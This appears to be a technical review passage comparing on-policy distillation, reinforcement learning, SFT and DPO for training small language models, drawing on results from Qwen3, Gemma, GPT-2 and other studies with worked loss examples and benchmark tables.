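A run in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) shows the usual steps, with a 30B teacher and a 4B student from the Qwen3 family:

1. Train the student on 20,000 model-written solutions from a public data set, with a mixture of SFT and distillation.
2. Give the student 50,000 new prompts and have it write four answers to each.
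3. Run the teacher over those answers to get its probability for every possible next token at each position.
4. Update the student so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's, and have the updated student write the next batch.

With π_T for the teacher and s_t for the prompt plus the first part of the student's answer, the loss in step 4 is

L = E_y∼π_θ [ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a|s_t) · log( π_θ(a|s_t) / π_T(a|s_t) ) ]

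The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability. (The forward KL in step 1 weights tokens by the teacher's.) If we treat the sampled answers as fixed, a training step moves the logit of token a in proportion to

π_θ(a|s) · ( K(s) − log[ π_θ(a|s) / π_T(a|s) ] )

where K(s) is the divergence at that position. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the small model has written "Ice floats because it is". The DPO column shows what happens at the same position if the small model's reply is the rejected answer in a pair, in units of the pair's weight.

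| Next token | Teacher | Student | DPO push | On-policy distillation push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| lighter | 0.34 | 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| colder | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.68 |

DPO lowers the probability of "colder" and redistributes what it removes in proportion to the student's own probabilities, so "lighter" gains three times as much as "less". Distillation narrows that ratio to 1.3 because the teacher gives more weight to "less". Distillation also has almost no effect where the two models already agree, whereas DPO acts on the whole rejected reply.

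Reverse KL shares a weakness with ADPA. Both train on the student's own answers, so the student learns little about good tokens to which it gives very low probability. If the student gave "less" a probability of only 0.001, the push on that token would be about 0.008 under reverse KL, compared with 0.60 under forward KL. This is a good reason to start with the teacher's text in step 1, so that good tokens gain some probability before the student trains on its own samples. Distillation also has a ceiling that DPO doesn't have in principle, because the distillation loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly.

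### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

The best-known test is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The Qwen team took an 8B model already trained on teachers' answers and trained it further in separate runs, one with reinforcement learning and one with on-policy distillation. Both runs used only mathematics and code prompts.

| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
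|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions (%) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the computing time. The teacher may have been Qwen3-32B, whose final version scored 81.4% on AIME 2024. If so, distillation closed 73% of the gap on that test and reinforcement learning closed 48%. The 1,800 hours reported for distillation are very unlikely to include the time spent training the teacher, so the saving applies only to developers who already have one.

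The Qwen team also claims that distillation widens the range of problems the model can solve. After distillation, the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exam, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one more problem solved.

Weak models are particularly hard to train with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the update favours answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers per problem, a model with a 10% success rate gets every answer wrong about 19% of the time, and a model with a 1% success rate does so about 85% of the time.

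Developers therefore select problems carefully. For its reasoning stage, the Qwen team kept 3,995 problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the model being trained. For the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL, the team had an early version of the 235B model try each multimodal question 16 times and dropped the questions it never got right (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A question that passes this filter may still be too hard for a 2B model to learn from. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher's probabilities carry information even when the student's whole answer is wrong.

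### Does it work below 2 billion parameters?

The Qwen team's comparison used an 8B model, so it did not test the smaller sizes that matter here. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) includes two smaller students. In one test, a 1.7B Qwen3 model learned from an 8B teacher through OPRD, a variant of on-policy distillation. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The OPRD student's update count does not include the 105 GRPO steps used to train its teacher for the task.

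The other test trained a 0.6B student to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, which ask who is lying and who is telling the truth, using an 8B teacher that solved 64.5% of them. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student improved at first, collapsed midway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher. With OPRD, the same student outperformed the teacher. So a wide gap doesn't rule out distillation at 0.6B, at least on a narrow task, but the ordinary method may be unstable.

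The student also may not need to keep writing new answers during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that stored student answers are often better training text than fresh ones, and recommends treating fresh sampling as a design choice instead of a default. ADPA already works from stored answers. If this finding holds for small students, a developer could generate the text once and run the teacher over it once, which would remove much of the computation and complexity.

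The full Qwen3 recipe still left its smallest model far behind. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3-0.6B scored 6.5 on Arena-Hard, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.9 and Qwen3-32B scored 92.8. On IFEval, the scores for the same models were 54.5%, 68.2% and 83.2%. Distillation from a strong teacher evidently doesn't make a 0.6B model competitive in open-ended chat, though we can't infer from these scores how a DPO-trained version would have done.

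### SFT, DPO or both on GPT-2

More SFT is the simplest alternative, and it needs neither a teacher's probabilities nor a program to check answers. Feng and Yang compared SFT, DPO and the two in sequence on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Their main task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, had about 283,000 training examples. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

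| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model gained 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 test pairs. Feng and Yang ran each version once and used those same pairs to pick the best checkpoint, so they rightly decline to call the differences significant.

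Other choices mattered more. Raising the number of training examples from 2,830 to 283,000 lifted SFT accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%. Even with training time fixed at about 15 minutes, two passes over the full data gave 86.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for ten passes over a tenth of it. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA added 2.2 points after SFT and 1.6 points after DPO. DPO helped the LoRA model more than the fully fine-tuned one, by 0.8 points. LoRA didn't shorten training here, although it usually appeals to developers with little hardware.

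This is a weak test of DPO, however, because the two losses are almost the same on this task. As printed, Feng and Yang's DPO loss has no reference policy. With only two labels, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference d between the model's two label scores. The losses are then

L_SFT = −log σ(d)

L_DPO = −log σ(βd)

Feng and Yang set β to 0.2, which makes DPO the same as SFT with the score difference reduced to a fifth. It would be surprising if the two methods had given very different results. Feng and Yang also attribute the close match to the similarity of the two training signals.

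The second task uses real preference pairs with an extreme gap between the chosen and rejected answers. GPT-2 had to continue a sonnet from its first three lines, with Shakespeare's own lines as the chosen answer and a continuation by the model as the rejected one. The score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences the continuation shares with Shakespeare's. DPO improved it by 0.19 points with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65 pairs. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, the best checkpoint was the one before any DPO. Repeating the SFT model's test with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so neither gain is clearly larger than the noise. chrF also gives no credit for a good sonnet that differs from Shakespeare's.

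These results favour putting resources into SFT data and full training first, in line with Li's finding that SFT on reference solutions beat DPO at 1.5B parameters. The sonnet experiment had too little data to show whether DPO adds anything once a small model has had enough SFT on open-ended tasks.

### Should alignment come before distillation?

Developers who use both distillation and preference training usually distil first and then align the small model, which takes less compute. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue for aligning the larger model first and then distilling it. A distilled model has low "recall", meaning that it keeps its teacher's common behaviours but loses many rare ones. If people want one of those rare behaviours, the distilled model may seldom produce it, which leaves alignment little to reinforce.

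Cha and Cho describe two ways preference optimisation can fail. A model can't be rewarded for answers it never writes, and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy discourages it from recovering lost behaviours.

The first argument is stronger. Suppose distillation has reduced the probability of a desirable answer to one in a million. Cha and Cho's language-model run of online DPO generated 128 answers at each of 2,000 steps, or 256,000 in total. If the probability stayed fixed, the desirable answer would have about a 23% chance of appearing at least once. But this problem affects only training on the model's own samples. If a frontier model writes the chosen answers, they are in the data however low their probability under the small model.

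The second argument is weaker as stated. Cha and Cho point out that in reinforcement learning, the penalty becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero. At any realistic probability, the penalty is modest. With β = 0.1, raising an answer from one in a million to 50% incurs a penalty of about 1.3 units of reward on that answer, which a clear preference could outweigh. They also claim that the DPO gradient almost vanishes when the reference policy gives the chosen answer a very low probability. That can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a σ factor of 0.5. The gradient fades only later, as in the ice example.

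The first experiment used a toy problem to compare aligning a model before distilling it with aligning it afterwards. The full distribution had eight clusters of points, of which the broader model covered six and the distilled model three or four. Each model was trained towards one target cluster with two reinforcement learning methods and with DPO, using 20 seeds per setting. Aligning the broader model before distilling it gave higher rewards almost throughout, and results usually varied less between seeds. With DPO on a fixed set of samples, rewards were still higher, but the variation between seeds was similar for both orders.

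The language model test used the SmolLM2 family. Cha and Cho trained a 360M model on text sampled from the 1.7B model, then compared two ways of producing an aligned 135M model. One distilled the 360M model to 135M and then aligned it. The other aligned the 360M model before distilling it. Averaged over three seeds, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards under both reinforcement learning and DPO. With DPO, the resulting model covered slightly less of the original distribution.

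Three features of this test limit what it shows about the training gap. The model that went through alignment first was 2.7 times as large, so its advantage may come from size rather than recall. Every text began with the single prompt "The". The reward came from another 135M model, which Cha and Cho trained on low-temperature samples. Such samples favour common text, so the language model test rewarded common behaviours, while the argument is about rare ones. A better test would use real preferences to align two models of the same size that differ only in how much of the teacher's range they kept. Cha and Cho acknowledge the artificial reward, the simple prompt and the small models as limitations.

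### What developers of small open models report

The Qwen team follows the order that Cha and Cho recommend, though it did not test the alternative. Its largest models go through four training stages, the last of which uses reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Where no rule or reference answer is available, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the replies. This last stage raised Qwen3-32B's Arena-Hard score from 88.5 to 92.8, measured with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The five smaller dense models, from 0.6B to 14B, skip all four stages and learn from the finished large models, so they pick up human preferences indirectly.

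The *Qwen3 Technical Report* supports this choice with the 8B comparison above and with preliminary experiments, which suggested that distillation gives better results than the four stages for a tenth of the GPU hours. Neither the comparison nor the experiments included DPO. The Qwen3-VL developers later used the same two phases for their lightweight models, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* only describes the phases.

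Google also starts from a teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large instruction-tuned model, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from models trained on human feedback, from running code and from checking answers to maths problems. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for the newer models, with an added mode for step-by-step reasoning. The smallest, E2B, has 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5 billion counting all its embeddings.

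E2B scores close to the 31B model in the same family on IFEval (94.6% to 98.9%), but well below it on MMLU-Pro (60.0% to 85.2%) and AIME 2026 (37.5% to 89.2%). Google DeepMind reports human preference ratings only for its two largest models, so the gap in chat quality is unknown. The report describes the training recipe without comparing it with any other, so readers can't tell from it which stage produced these results.

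*Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a 370M reasoning model trained partly on a few million documents written by larger models, with the teacher chosen according to task difficulty. Its developers call these documents critical because they teach the model to follow instructions and use knowledge it already has. After SFT, they ran reinforcement learning on a single desktop machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark, which shows that a small team can use reinforcement learning at this size.

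Some developers, including Liquid AI for its LFM2 models and Hugging Face for SmolLM3, have kept DPO-style losses. Hugging Face tested which of these losses worked best but did not compare them with distillation.

### When DPO still has the advantage

DPO is most useful where no program can check the answer. A program can check whether a reply has the required number of words, but not whether an explanation of why ice floats would make sense to a ten-year-old. A developer who has people's judgements on such replies can train on them directly with DPO, without the reward model that reinforcement learning would need.

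The saving may come with some loss of quality. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a comparison on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences, in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning 42% of the time and the DPO model 30%, with 28% ties. It attributes DPO's weakness to preference data that cover too few of the possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data compare only the first two. DPO can minimise its loss by reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero, no matter how it splits the remaining probability between the chosen answer and the third. Nobody has judged the third answer, and for a small model it could easily be a bad one.

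DPO also works when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with most proprietary models, because it needs only the teacher's text or preference judgements. SFT on the same text is the obvious alternative, and it beat DPO on MT-Bench for Gao and colleagues' 1B student. It makes sense to try SFT first and then check whether DPO adds anything.

SFT isn't a good substitute for DPO when the available answers are no better than the model's own. Trained on such answers, Geng and colleagues' 3B model got worse with SFT and slightly better with DPO. A 0.5B model will rarely lack better answers to imitate in general chat, but it may lack them in a specialised field or a language that larger models handle badly. There, people can say which of two poor replies is better, but nobody has written many good ones.
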